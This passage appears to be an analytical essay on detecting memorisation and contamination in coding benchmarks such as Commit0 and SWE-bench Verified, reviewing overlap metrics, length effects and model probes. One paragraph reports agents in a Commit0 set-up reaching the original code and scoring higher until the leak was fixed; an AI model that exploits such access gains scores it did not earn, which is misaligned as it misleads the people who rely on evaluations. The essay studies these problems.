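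*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, October 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score on 12 of the 16 libraries. Its average is therefore at least 75%, even if it failed every test in the other four. At this level, one can no longer argue that models pass too few tests for memorisation to matter.

Samway and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues concluded. They call Commit0-Lite close to saturated and think this is probably because leading models train on its public libraries. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not measure overlap.

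Their results also suggest another explanation. On ProgramBench, which also uses public programs, GPT-5.6 Sol working alone averaged at most 0.58 out of 1, so training on public code is evidently not enough for a near-perfect score. As Samway and colleagues point out, Commit0 provides the file layout, the function stubs and all the unit tests, which leaves the model little to discover, whereas on ProgramBench it has to work out what the program does by running it. Commit0 may have become easy mainly because models got better at filling in functions and fixing test failures. The pass rates alone cannot show how much each explanation contributes.

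Some high scores came from access to the original code. Neubig (2026) reports in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index* that agents in one Commit0 set-up could reach this code, and that scores fell once the maintainers fixed the problem. MiniMax-M2.5 dropped from 50.0% to 18.8%, and GPT-5.2-Codex from 62.5% to 50.0%. All these scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, so they are probably the share of libraries in which every test passed, and they are not comparable with the pass rates in the table.

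Code that a model looks up and code that it recalls produce the same n-gram overlap. High overlap is evidence of memorisation only if the model had no way to read the original during the task, so anyone repeating the test needs to check the record of what the agent did as well as the code it submitted.

### Details missing from the overlap test

Zhao and colleagues do not say which piece of code supplies the denominator in the overlap score. If they measured containment, a function that looks "copied whole" may reproduce only half of the original. They also do not name a tokeniser, so it is unclear how much code a 10-gram covers.

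The paper also gives no summary figures, such as the number of functions with an overlap above 80% or the median overlap for functions of a given length. A plot with one dot per function shows the general pattern, but some dots hide others. This makes it hard to judge whether functions with near-total overlap make up 5% of the total or 30%, which would lead to quite different conclusions.

There is also no baseline for how much overlap to expect from a programmer, or a model, that had never seen the library but had the same signatures, docstrings and tests. If such a programmer would match 25% of the functions almost exactly, then near-total overlap in 30% of them would mostly reflect the same code being written independently.

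The plot does not show whether the copied functions were the ones that passed their tests, which is the most important omission, at least for the claim about scores. If a model copied one function in five and passed 18% of the tests, the copied functions could account for nearly all of those passes or hardly any.

Other benchmark designers have since examined passing solutions separately. *DDBench* (2026), a benchmark of debugging in distributed systems (programs that run across several computers), compared all 204 passing patches with the original fixes. Forty-four shared no line with the fix. Of the 155 others that the researchers could analyse, 90 overlapped with the fix only partially and 38 made equivalent but not identical changes. Only five contained the whole original fix. The paper reports no strong evidence of memorisation, but notes that measuring overlap cannot rule it out.

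Raghavendra and colleagues also compared only passing solutions. They reasoned that if models were reproducing gold patches, many solutions would have a similarity close to 1, but they found no such cluster. Zhao and colleagues did find a group of near-identical functions on Commit0, so there is more reason to examine how those functions affected the score.

Answering that would take some work, because a unit test often calls several functions and there is no simple list matching tests to functions. A researcher would have to record which functions ran during each test, then compare the overlap of functions run by passing tests with that of functions run by failing ones. Even a strong association would not prove that recall caused the passes, since an easy function is more likely both to match the original and to work. The researcher should therefore compare functions of similar length and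 difficulty.

The documentation for the released code does not fill these gaps. The Commit0 README describes commands for setting up the libraries, running and scoring the tests, linting the code and configuring an agent, but none for measuring overlap. A script for that could still exist elsewhere in the code. The README also gives the number of libraries as 57, while the paper gives 54, so repeating the test might not cover exactly the same functions.

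The released tools make a repeat fairly practical. The test command can run the original code as well as the model's. It can also record which parts of the code the tests execute (coverage), which would be a start on linking functions to tests.

The agent's settings also affect how much overlap to expect. By default, the released agent leaves the specification and the unit tests out of the model's prompt, but the user can include either. A model that sees neither has less to guide it towards the original names and structure. A close match from that model would therefore be better evidence of recall than the same match from a model that had read both.

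## Why shorter functions overlap more

Memorisation is only one possible reason why the model in the Commit0 test reproduced short functions more often than long ones. Short functions also contain fewer tokens to get wrong, there are fewer sensible ways to write them, and much of their text turns up in unrelated programs. Short code probably recurs more often in training data, though, so memorisation may well explain part of the effect.

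### Fewer tokens to get wrong

Suppose again that each token in a generated function matches the reference with probability p, independently of the others. The expected 10-gram score is then p¹⁰, regardless of the function's length. At p = 0.95, it is about 60% for both a 15-token function and a 100-token function.

A model is less likely to copy a longer function exactly, because every token has to match. If each token matches independently with probability p, a function of L tokens matches with probability p^L. At p = 0.95, that is 46% for 15 tokens and 0.6% for 100, even with no difference in memorisation.

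Short functions also score 0% more often. A 15-token function has six 10-grams, all of which contain the sixth to tenth tokens, so one wrong token there reduces the score to 0%. One wrong token in the middle of a 100-token function breaks only ten of its 91. The table shows how often each extreme occurs at p = 0.95.

| Tokens | 10-grams | Chance of scoring 100% | Chance of scoring 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
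| 10 | 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 15 | 6 | 46% | 25% |
| 30 | 21 | 21% | 2% |
| 50 | 41 | 8% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 91 | 0.6% | Under 0.001% |

In a plot of these scores against function length, short functions would cluster at the top and bottom, and long ones would mostly fall in between. Nearly all the "copied" functions would be short.

Functions with fewer than ten tokens have no 10-gram score, so the left end of a plot of overlap against function length depends on how a study treats them. Counting them as 0% makes the shortest functions look like the model's most original work, while counting identical ones as 100% may make the shortest functions look the most heavily copied.

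### Fewer ways to write them

Many short functions do a routine job. A getter returns a stored value, and a wrapper passes its arguments on to another function. Python also has special methods, whose fixed names tell the language how to compare, count or print objects. This one compares two version numbers:

```python
def __eq__(self, other):
    if not isinstance(other, Version):
        return NotImplemented
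    return self.parts == other.parts
```

The names `self` and `other` come from the signature, `Version` and `parts` come from the rest of the class, and returning `NotImplemented` for an object of another type is standard in Python. The body has 19 tokens and therefore ten 10-grams, and a programmer who had never seen the library could easily match all ten.

A prompt usually determines a larger share of a short function than of a long one. If the signature and docstring determine about ten tokens of the body, those tokens make up two thirds of a 15-token body but only a tenth of a 100-token one.

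Even where several versions would work, programmers tend to choose the same one. Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?*, rewrote code without changing its meaning and found that the rewritten versions generally had less common structures than the originals. In a study with human subjects, preferences also aligned with how predictable a language model rated the code. A model that picks the most predictable version will therefore often pick the one the original programmer wrote.

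Generated code can be highly similar to the original when a model starts from real signatures and docstrings. In *A Large-scale Class-level Benchmark Dataset for Code Generation with LLMs*, Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025) collected 842,656 Python classes from 13,174 public projects and removed the function bodies to leave skeletons. They had GPT-4 complete 100 of the better-documented skeletons and compared the results with the original classes.

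The average BLEU score was 0.59, and the average ROUGE-L score was 0.80. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps, and divides its length by that of the reference. On average, 85% of GPT-4's single tokens, 73% of its 2-grams and 65% of its 3-grams also occurred in the original. If each token matched independently with a probability of 85%, the pⁿ formula would give 72% for 2-grams and 61% for 3-grams, so the actual matches are slightly more clustered.

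Shorter functions overlap more partly because the reference and generated versions both contain the skeleton from the prompt, including signatures and docstrings. In the paper's example, a class that works out the subdomain of a web request, GPT-4 wrote four lines of code, and the rest of its output was text from the prompt. The original searches the address with a pattern and logs a warning if nothing matches, while GPT-4's code splits the address at the dots. The new code has little in common with the original, but two signatures and three docstrings match almost entirely.

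Rahman and colleagues also acknowledge that GPT-4's training data may include some of these projects, so their scores reflect text supplied in the prompt, convergence and possibly recall. They didn't test the effect of length, which they list as a question for future research. The experiment shows that a BLEU score of 0.59 can be ordinary when the comparison includes the prompt's text.

### Phrases that unrelated programs share

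Code is so repetitive that a short match is often weak evidence of where the text came from. In *A Study of the Uniqueness of Source Code*, Gabel and Su (2010) measured how much of a software project one could assemble from pieces of other projects. They used about 6,000 projects in C, C++ and Java, with more than 400 million lines of code.

For a given run length, they counted a token as redundant if any run containing it also occurred elsewhere in the collection. They ignored import statements and matches between files that were duplicates or had the same name. They then repeated the measurement with variable and function names replaced by neutral labels. The table gives the share of redundant tokens in the median project, as a range across the three languages.

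| Run length in tokens | Original names | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 54.5–69.5% | 97.9–98.3% |
| 20 | 3.2–9.6% | 48.1–72.2% |
| 35 | 0.9–4.1% | 9.8–23.0% |
| 77 | 0.1–2.0% | 1.6–4.9% |
| 120 | 0.0–1.4% | 0.7–2.7% |

Most 6-token runs also appear in other projects, while a 35-token run with its original names is usually unique to its project. Redundancy falls steeply as runs grow from 6 to 20 tokens, a range that includes the 10-grams and 12-grams used in memorisation checks. Replacing the names makes chance matches much more likely, so a check that does this to catch renamed copies needs much longer runs to rule out coincidence.

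These percentages are not expected overlap scores. Gabel and Su searched a huge collection for a match, whereas an overlap score compares a function with one reference, so there are far fewer opportunities for a chance match. But the two functions in an overlap test do the same job, which makes shared phrases more likely.

Hindle, Barr and colleagues measured repetition in *On the Naturalness of Software* (2012) by trying to predict each token from the few before it. Their models were tables of n-gram counts, built from most of a collection and tested on the rest. They measured the remaining uncertainty in bits, where one bit is equivalent to a choice between two equally likely tokens and two bits to a choice between four.

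For English, uncertainty about the next word stayed just under 8 bits, equivalent to choosing among roughly 250 equally likely words. For ten Java projects it was much lower, in some cases under 2 bits, or fewer than four equally likely tokens. Using more than the previous two or three tokens barely improved the predictions. Today's language models predict code far better than these n-gram tables did, so they are more likely to match a reference without having seen it.

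Strict grammar explains only part of this overlap. *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018) found that Java remained more repetitive than English after accounting for its simpler syntax, and concluded that programmers choose to write repetitively.

Some of the repetition is also specific to a project. Hindle and colleagues found that a model built from one Java project always predicted that project better than models built from the other nine did. A benchmark that shows the model the surrounding files, as Commit0 does, lets it pick up the project's usual names and phrases during the task, so it can match them without having memorised them.

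Shared phrases are a particular problem for BLEU, which compares runs of only one to four tokens. In *CrystalBLEU*, Eghbali and Pradel (2022) proposed removing the most common n-grams before calculating the score. They report that this separates similar from dissimilar code 1.9 to 4.5 times better than BLEU and an earlier variant for code.

*CodeBERTScore* (2023) gives figures for 6,958 solutions to 278 programming-contest problems. In Java, two solutions to the same problem scored on average only 2.36 times as high on BLEU as two solutions to different problems. Removing common n-grams raised this ratio to 5.96. In C++, the ratio rose from 2.51 to 6.94. Removing common n-grams probably helps a 10-gram score less, since unrelated programs share far fewer runs of that length.

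### Duplicates in training data

Short functions are easy to reuse, which gives a model more chances to memorise them. A five-line helper that removes duplicates from a list works in almost any program. A 60-line function usually calls other parts of its own project, so copying it elsewhere takes more work.

Programmers also copy from the same public sources. *Stack Overflow in Github* (2017) compared Python functions on GitHub with code on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Almost 4 million of the GitHub functions, more than 1% of the total, had exactly the same tokens as a snippet on the site, ignoring spacing. The comparison can't show who copied whom, and some matches may be coincidences, but either way the repeated text is in the training data of a model trained on GitHub.

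Only one cause of the length effect, duplication, involves memorisation. Meeus and colleagues found that functions a model reproduced nearly word for word had many more near-copies in its training data than other functions did.

Even when a model recalls a short function, it may not have learned it from the benchmark's library. It could have learned the `__eq__` method above from thousands of other classes. Such recall would help just as much with an unpublished library, so it gives little reason to distrust the benchmark score.

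### How much a match is worth

A near-exact match is much stronger evidence of recall when the function is long. Suppose a model that recalls a function matches each token of the reference with probability 0.999, and a model that works the function out does so with probability 0.95. These numbers are invented, but the probability should be higher for recalled code, since each correct token makes the next one easier to recall.

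A model has a 99% chance of producing an exact copy of a 15-token function if it recalls the function and a 46% chance if it doesn't, so recall only about doubles the chance. For a 100-token function, the chances are 90% and 0.6%, so recall makes an exact copy about 150 times as likely. If the model recalls one function in 20 at both lengths, recall accounts for about 10% of the exact copies among the 15-token functions and 89% among the 100-token ones.

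*LiCoEval* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models name the right licence when they reproduce open-source code. The models' training data was usually unknown, so the study used copyright law's standard of "striking similarity", meaning similarity too close for independent creation to explain. Courts consider how unusual or complex the shared parts are and whether both works contain the same mistakes, so a short getter would almost never meet the standard.

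However, length is only a rough guide to how many choices a programmer had. A Python constructor with 20 arguments may only store each one, in lines such as `self.host = host` and `self.port = port`. At five tokens per line, that is 100 tokens that anyone could write from the signature. Meeus and colleagues found that a model reproduced some functions of 10 to 50 lines nearly word for word without direct exposure to them. They suggest this may be because the code was predictable boilerplate or because the model's earlier training data contained near-identical code.

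### Correcting for length

Researchers can reduce the length effect in several ways, and these give quite different results for the same code. The table below describes nine functions from an invented library, with only their bodies compared. The longest shared run is the longest common substring, counted in tokens.

| Function | Tokens | 10-grams | Matching 10-grams | Containment | Longest shared run |
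|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `__len__` | 7 | 0 | 0 | No score | 7 |
| `close` | 12 | 3 | 3 | 100% | 12 |
| `first` | 15 | 6 | 6 | 100% | 15 |
| `read` | 16 | 7 | 0 | 0% | 5 |
| `__eq__` | 19 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 19 |
| `__init__` | 100 | 91 | 91 | 100% | 100 |
| `parse_date` | 120 | 111 | 99 | 89% | 108 |
| `merge` | 150 | 141 | 12 | 9% | 14 |
| `render` | 200 | 191 | 0 | 0% | 8 |

`__eq__` is the method shown earlier, and `__init__` is the constructor that stores 20 arguments. Without correction, the eight scored functions average 62%, and five score above 80%. Someone who saw only these figures might conclude that the model had memorised most of the library.

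Xu and colleagues extracted 74.8 million Python functions from a model's training data and found that the median body had six lines. To exclude trivial code, they tested only functions with longer bodies. Meeus and colleagues set a minimum of ten lines. Gabel and Su counted an average of about seven tokens per line in their three languages. At that rate, six lines is roughly 40 tokens, and exact repeats of that length are rare in other projects.

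With a 40-token minimum, four of the invented functions remain. Their overlap averages 49%, and two exceed 80%. However, a six-line cut-off removes at least half of all Python functions, including many that a benchmark's tests depend on. The constructor also passes the minimum, although its text is entirely predictable.

Instead of discarding short functions, a study can report results by length band. Here, three of the four scored functions under 40 tokens have overlap above 80%, compared with two of the four longer ones. Bands are most useful for comparing two models or two sets of tasks, because functions are then compared with others of similar length. The bands should be based on the length of the reference function, which is the same for every model. Otherwise, a long function would be counted as short if a model wrote a shortened version of it.

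A plain average gives `close`, with 12 tokens, as much influence as `render`, with 200. Weighting each score by the function's length in tokens lowers the average from 62% to 42%. Pooling all the 10-grams gives a similar result, 39%. Both describe how much of the code matches, which is often more informative than how many functions match. But one long, predictable function can then have a large effect. The constructor alone contributes 16 of the 42 percentage points.

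Under the *CrystalBLEU* software's instructions, users remove common n-grams by counting every run of one to four tokens in a large body of code and ignoring the 500 most frequent. *David vs. Goliath* (2025), which uses the method to assess generated driving scenarios, gives a recommended range of 100 to 1,000 for Java and C++. A 10-gram check would need its own list of common 10-grams.

The check would probably also need to replace names when deciding which 10-grams are common. Few other projects store the same 20 arguments in the same order, so most of the constructor's 10-grams look rare. With the names replaced, its lines are all alike, so all 91 of its 10-grams reduce to five patterns that occur in many Python classes. The check can still use the original names when looking for matches.

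If the list covers every 10-gram in `close`, `first`, `__eq__` and `__init__`, and none in the other four functions, those four average 24% and only `parse_date` scores above 80%. But the list has to be built from code that excludes copies of the benchmark's library. Other projects often include whole copies of popular libraries, which could make a library's most distinctive code look common and remove the best evidence of recall.

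The longest shared run needs no minimum function length, because a 19-token function can't produce a run longer than 19 tokens. Only `__init__` and `parse_date` have a run of at least 40 tokens. The longest run in `merge` is 14 tokens, so its 12 matching 10-grams come from short fragments. As with 10-gram scores, a low value doesn't rule out a copy with renamed variables. Long functions also have more places where a run could occur by chance, but this matters little for runs of 40 tokens or more unless the code is very predictable.

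After the corrections, `parse_date` is the best candidate for recall, since it is long, shares a run of 108 tokens with the reference and contains none of the listed common phrases. Someone would still have to read the shared run, because the match is weak evidence too if most of the run is a table of month names and their lengths, which any programmer would write in the same order.

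## Comparing overlap on published tasks and on newer ones

Measuring the same model's overlap on older and newer tasks can help separate recall from convergence. Overlap that comes from ordinary coding skill should be about the same on any two comparable sets, while overlap that comes from recall should be higher on tasks whose solutions were public before the model's training ended. Outsiders can run this comparison on commercial models, since it needs no access to training data. Finding two comparable sets is hard, though, because a model will also match the reference more often on tasks that are easier or more conventional.

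Liang and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of this kind in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, using SWE-bench Verified as the published set. OpenAI released these 500 tasks in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench and rejected those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes them as mainly simple bugs in a few well-known repositories. Developers soon reported scores on them for nearly every major model, so by 2025 the tasks and their solutions had many opportunities to enter training data.

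### Rewriting the fixed functions

For each task, Liang and colleagues removed every function that the human fix had changed. They gave the model the issue text, the rest of each file the fix had changed, and the names of the missing functions, but no signatures, docstrings or other files. The model had one attempt to write the functions with the bug fixed.

In one task, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reports that a class rejects an argument called `store_cv_values`. The model can learn from the report what to change, but little about how the rest of the missing code should look. Liang and colleagues therefore argue that a model must have seen the original text to achieve high overlap with it. They measured overlap as capped 5-gram containment in the fixed function.

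They tested eight models on six sets of tasks. The table gives the results for four of the models.

| Task set | Tasks | Claude 4 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 34.9% | 15.0% | 8.3% | 3.6% |
| Other tasks from the full SWE-bench | 200 | 28.7% | 14.1% | 7.9% | 3.6% |
| Recent issues from the same repositories | 217 | 18.2% | 9.8% | 6.1% | 2.1% |
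| Seven other popular Python repositories | 245 | 13.9% | 7.4% | 6.0% | 2.5% |
| RefactorBench (hand-written refactoring tasks) | 39 | 18.1% | 8.7% | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| C# tasks built like SWE-bench | 75 | 16.4% | 14.5% | 11.5% | 9.8% |

All eight models' code overlapped more with the reference implementations on SWE-bench Verified than on recent issues from the same repositories. For Claude 4 Opus, the overlap was nearly twice as high. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised particular benchmark solutions, and that general familiarity with the repositories can't explain the results.

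The low figures for o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, show that the tasks don't force a model to write the original text. But the paper doesn't report whether the rewritten functions passed their unit tests, so o3-mini may have written working code that differed from the original, or code that didn't work.

Even o3-mini had 1.7 times as much overlap on SWE-bench Verified as on the recent issues. Across the eight models, the ratio ran from 1.4 to 1.9. This could mean that they all recalled the published tasks to a similar degree, relative to their usual overlap, or that the functions in SWE-bench Verified are more predictable for any model.

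A moderate difference in predictability between two sets of functions could nearly double the score. Under the pⁿ formula from the Commit0 section, which is crude, a 5-gram score of 34.9% corresponds to a token-level match of about 81%, and a score of 18.2% to about 71%.

### How comparable the tasks are

Not all of the "recent" issues are newer than the models. Liang and colleagues say that most of them date from after SWE-bench's collection period, and SWE-bench came out in 2023. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, by Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), gives March 2025 as the end of Claude 4's training data. Claude 4 Opus may therefore have trained on some of the recent fixes, which would raise its overlap on the recent set and make the measured gap too small. This flaw makes the size of the effect uncertain but doesn't weaken the case for recall.

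The way OpenAI chose the tasks is a more serious problem. Its reviewers kept tasks with clear descriptions, which help a model write the expected fix. Liang and colleagues describe no similar review of the recent issues. Clearer descriptions could also explain why Claude 4 Opus scored 6.2 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than on other SWE-bench tasks, which were already public before the Verified selection was made. Liang and colleagues attribute that gap to the wider circulation of the Verified tasks.

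The paper compares the tasks on two properties, the number of code files in the repository and the length of the issue text. SWE-bench Verified and the C# set are similar on both. SWE-bench Verified averages 764 files and 451 tokens, and the C# set averages 717 files and 586 tokens. RefactorBench has larger repositories, and its instructions average only 15 tokens. But the paper doesn't give these figures for the recent issues or the seven other repositories, which are the most useful comparisons. It also doesn't give the length of the missing functions, which matters because short code is more likely to match by chance.

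The C# results show how much overlap depends on the type of code. o3-mini's overlap was 2.7 times as high on the C# tasks as on SWE-bench Verified, a larger ratio than any model had between SWE-bench Verified and the recent issues. GPT-4.1 also had its highest overlap on C#. The C# functions seem to contain more standard code, which is a more likely explanation than both models having memorised them more thoroughly than SWE-bench Verified, the most widely used coding benchmark of the time.

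The kind of task also affects overlap. On SWE Atlas, passing refactoring patches by Claude Opus 4.6 had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.51 with the gold patches. Raghavendra and colleagues also compared model-written tests with the reference tests, and for Claude Opus 4.7 the similarity was 0.10. The models differ slightly, and their exposure to the two sets of solutions might too, but refactoring mostly rearranges existing code, while a programmer can name and arrange tests in many ways. RefactorBench would therefore be a poor baseline for bug fixes even if it were larger.

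The seven other repositories include NumPy, pandas and PyTorch, which any large code model has almost certainly trained on. Claude 4 Opus's overlap on their tasks was only 13.9%, so training on a popular repository is evidently not enough to produce an overlap of 35%. However, the paper doesn't date these tasks, so they can't show how much overlap to expect when a model has not seen the fix.

Better models are also better at predicting code they haven't seen, so their overlap with reference implementations can rise without more memorisation. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, overlap rose by a factor of 2.3 on SWE-bench Verified and by a factor of 1.9 on the recent issues. Most of the increase therefore appeared on both sets, and only the remainder is specific to the published tasks.

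Publishing the scores for individual functions would show whether Claude 4 Opus's average came mainly from exact copies or from partial matches everywhere. Exact copies would be much stronger evidence of recall, and readers could check how predictable the copied functions were.

### Closer to the fix or to the bug

A model can also score well by recalling the old, buggy function, so Liang and colleagues also reported Δ5, which is the overlap with the fixed function minus the overlap with the buggy one.

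For Claude 4 Opus, the difference was +6.2 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, +4.0 on other SWE-bench tasks and +2.3 on the seven other repositories. On the recent issues it was −2.0, so the model's code was closer to the buggy version. Six of the eight models had a negative difference on the recent issues.

These figures imply that Claude 4 Opus's overlap with the buggy functions was 28.7% on SWE-bench Verified (34.9 − 6.2) and 20.2% on the recent issues (18.2 + 2.0). Comparing its code only with the buggy versions would therefore still leave a gap of 8.5 points between the published and recent tasks, about half the original 16.7. That half has nothing to do with the solutions and could reflect either better recall of old code or more predictable functions.

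The other half is more interesting because it concerns the change the task asks for. Liang and colleagues attribute the positive differences to memorised fixes and the negative ones to patches too new for the models to have seen. But a model that works out a fix will also write code closer to the fixed version. If the recent issues were harder or less clearly described, models would solve fewer of them, and the difference would fall without any change in memorisation.

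Running the unit tests on the rewritten functions would help settle this, because the comparison could then be limited to functions that work. If Claude 4 Opus still followed the original fixes more closely on SWE-bench Verified, a difference in success rates could not be the reason.

The C# results further complicate the interpretation because the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models had differences of roughly +3 to +5 points, larger than those of the Claude models. Liang and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have trained on more C# code, or removed fewer duplicates from it, but they could not check this.

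### Completing the fix from the lines before it

In their prefix-completion test, Liang and colleagues gave the model the code just before each block changed by the fix, without the issue description, and asked it to continue. If the continuation exactly matched the fixed version of at least one block, they counted the task as compromised.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified tasks with at least one exact match |
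|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 31.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 21.4% |
| GPT-4o (May and August 2024 versions) | 18.4% and 18.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 12.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.1% |
| o3-mini | 11.7% |

A match with the bug fix is more informative than overlap across a whole function. The prompt doesn't indicate that the code has a bug, so a model trained only on the old version would tend to reproduce that version. A model that writes the fix has either memorised it or produced it because it is the more natural continuation.

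The second possibility is common enough to matter. Many fixes add a check for a missing value or pass an argument that the author forgot, and a good programmer might write the same thing without knowing it had ever been left out. Some changed blocks are only one line long, which makes an accidental match more likely.

Counting a task as compromised after a single match also inflates the figures. If a model that has never seen the fixes has a 5% chance of matching any given block, this rule would flag 5% of tasks with one changed block, 23% of those with five and 40% of those with ten. The share of changed blocks that matched would be a fairer measure, especially if one-line blocks were counted separately.

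The most important omission is a set of newer tasks. Liang and colleagues ran this test only on SWE-bench Verified, so nobody knows how often Claude 4 Opus would have matched fixes written after its training ended. If it matched 5% of them, the 31.6% match rate on SWE-bench Verified would be very strong evidence of recall, but if it matched 25%, most of the SWE-bench Verified matches would be ordinary prediction.

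The two tests also rank the models differently on memorisation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more overlap than GPT-4.1 in the function test (18.5% against 8.3%) but fewer exact matches in this one. At least one of the tests must be measuring something besides memorisation, such as how closely a model follows the surrounding style.

### Guessing which file to change

A third test measures knowledge of a project instead of shared text. Liang and colleagues asked models to name the file that needed fixing, given only the issue and the repository's name. OpenAI's o3 was right on 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 59% of the recent issues. These figures fell to 70% and 50% when they excluded issues whose descriptions contained file paths or import statements, so the gap didn't come from paths in the text.

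Prathifkumar and colleagues ran a similar test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Given only the issue, Claude 3.5 named every file changed by the fix on 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 12% of issues in BeetleBox, a set of bugs from other projects. Much of this difference may come from the number of files per fix. With a list of the repository's files, the model found at least one correct file for 69% of BeetleBox issues but every correct file for only 21%, which suggests that many BeetleBox fixes involve several files. The corresponding figures for SWE-bench Verified were 84% and 76%.

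Finding at least one correct file is therefore a better comparison. Claude 3.5, given only the issue, found one on 73% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 35% of 109 tasks from January 2025, after its training data ended. When it was given the file list, the gap disappeared (84% and 87%). The model evidently knew the layout of the SWE-bench projects unusually well, but it could have learned this from the projects themselves or from the benchmark tasks.

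### OpenAI's probes and the end of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same. Its investigation began when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly specify. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, in its written reasoning, recalled the parameter from around version 4.1 of Django, a web framework, and predicted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

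This is unusually direct evidence, because the model used its knowledge during the task and that knowledge helped it pass. If all 31 solutions depended on recall, they would account for 6.2 percentage points of the score, though OpenAI doesn't say how many did.

In the probes described earlier, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. One judge model rated how much new detail the answers contained. In the most serious cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. People then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

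All three models reproduced details of gold patches. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the Astropy code and comment described earlier. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, produced the fix for a Django username check with the correct line numbers. The fix changes the end of one search pattern and would be fairly easy to guess, but the line numbers would not be.

GPT-5.2 received the ID and part of a sentence from another Django task and wrote the two lines that the fix had added. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but the model put the lines too early in the function, where they would reject any login that passes the user's identifier under another name, such as `email`. The model had memorised the text of the fix, but applying it as recalled would have introduced a bug.

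OpenAI published a few examples but not the number of tasks each model could reproduce. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate this in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. Human experts revealed each issue to a model piece by piece, from general to specific, and checked whether it produced details they had not yet given it. For each of the four models tested, they found evidence of recall on more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and recall of specific patch or test content on more than 18%.

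The 18% figure is more useful than the 65%, because the 65% includes tasks where the model only named an affected file or function, which it might infer from the issue. Even the 18% needs a baseline, since a model can guess a short patch once it knows enough about the bug. The experts did not repeat the exercise on newer tasks, which could have provided one.

OpenAI also ran its probe on SWE-Bench Pro. It found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete gold patch. In Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, an interview with two OpenAI researchers, Olivia Watkins says that a couple of models seemed slightly familiar with one or two of the repositories. The comparison supports the view that SWE-bench Verified is unusually exposed. But she also says that SWE-Bench Pro's problems are bigger, and a longer patch is harder to reproduce in full, even for a model that has memorised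 parts of it.

OpenAI's other reason for dropping SWE-bench Verified was that engineers auditing 138 of its tasks found serious flaws in 82 (the 59.4% mentioned earlier). In 49, the tests required details that a correct solution could implement differently. In 26, they checked for features missing from the description. For example, one task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one problem, but its tests cover three. The other seven had various faults. Since OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, the 59.4% doesn't apply to the benchmark as a whole.

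The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so if they were impossible without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%. In April 2026 Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, wrote on the programmers' forum Hacker News that the best score had reached 93.9%. A model with that score must have solved at least 51 of the 82 tasks. Recall would explain this, as it does for `edit_only`, but the model may also have guessed some of the required names from the conventions of the surrounding code. OpenAI called the flawed tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", which is consistent with both explanations.

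Press described the benchmark as saturated and said that models with lower scores still had room to improve. Another commenter replied that this didn't answer OpenAI's points about memorisation and unfair tests. In a June post, Press (2026) argued that models don't memorise the answers just because the data is public, since scores on SWE-bench and ProgramBench started near 0%.

The SWE-bench repositories were public when the first models failed on them, so public code doesn't automatically produce high scores. But those early failures are weak evidence about models trained years later on newer data with many more copies of the fixes, and they don't explain how Gemini 3 Flash could give the correct line numbers.

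## Comparing with a model that never saw the code

Comparisons of older and newer tasks are inconclusive because the tasks can differ in more than their age. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving the same prompt to two similar models, only one of which trained on the function being tested. If only that model reproduces the function, the likely reason is that it saw the function in training. The function's length, difficulty and predictability can't explain the difference because they are the same for both models.

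### Counterfactual memorisation

Whether code counts as counterfactually memorised depends on what a model would have written without that code in its training data. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) point out that if a prompt ends with `range(10`, nearly any code model will add a closing bracket, whether or not it has seen the file the prompt came from. They therefore count an example as memorised only if a model trained on it completes it correctly and a model trained without it does not.

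Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, introduced the idea for language models, as a score for each training document x:

memorisation of x = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

Accuracy here is the share of a document's tokens that a model predicts correctly from the tokens before them. If models that trained on the document predict 90% of its tokens correctly and other models predict 40%, the score is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5.

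The formula uses averages because training is partly random, so two models can differ for reasons unrelated to any one document. Training a separate pair of models for every document would also take far too much compute. Zhang and colleagues instead trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Each document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from that of about 300, so they could score every document using the same 400 models.

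Formulaic text scored low because models could predict it without having seen it. Very difficult text also scored low, because models failed to learn it even when trained on it. Documents of intermediate difficulty scored highest.

Training 400 copies of a large model is impractical, so later studies, including one by Pappu and colleagues, use a single model that was not trained on any of the test examples.

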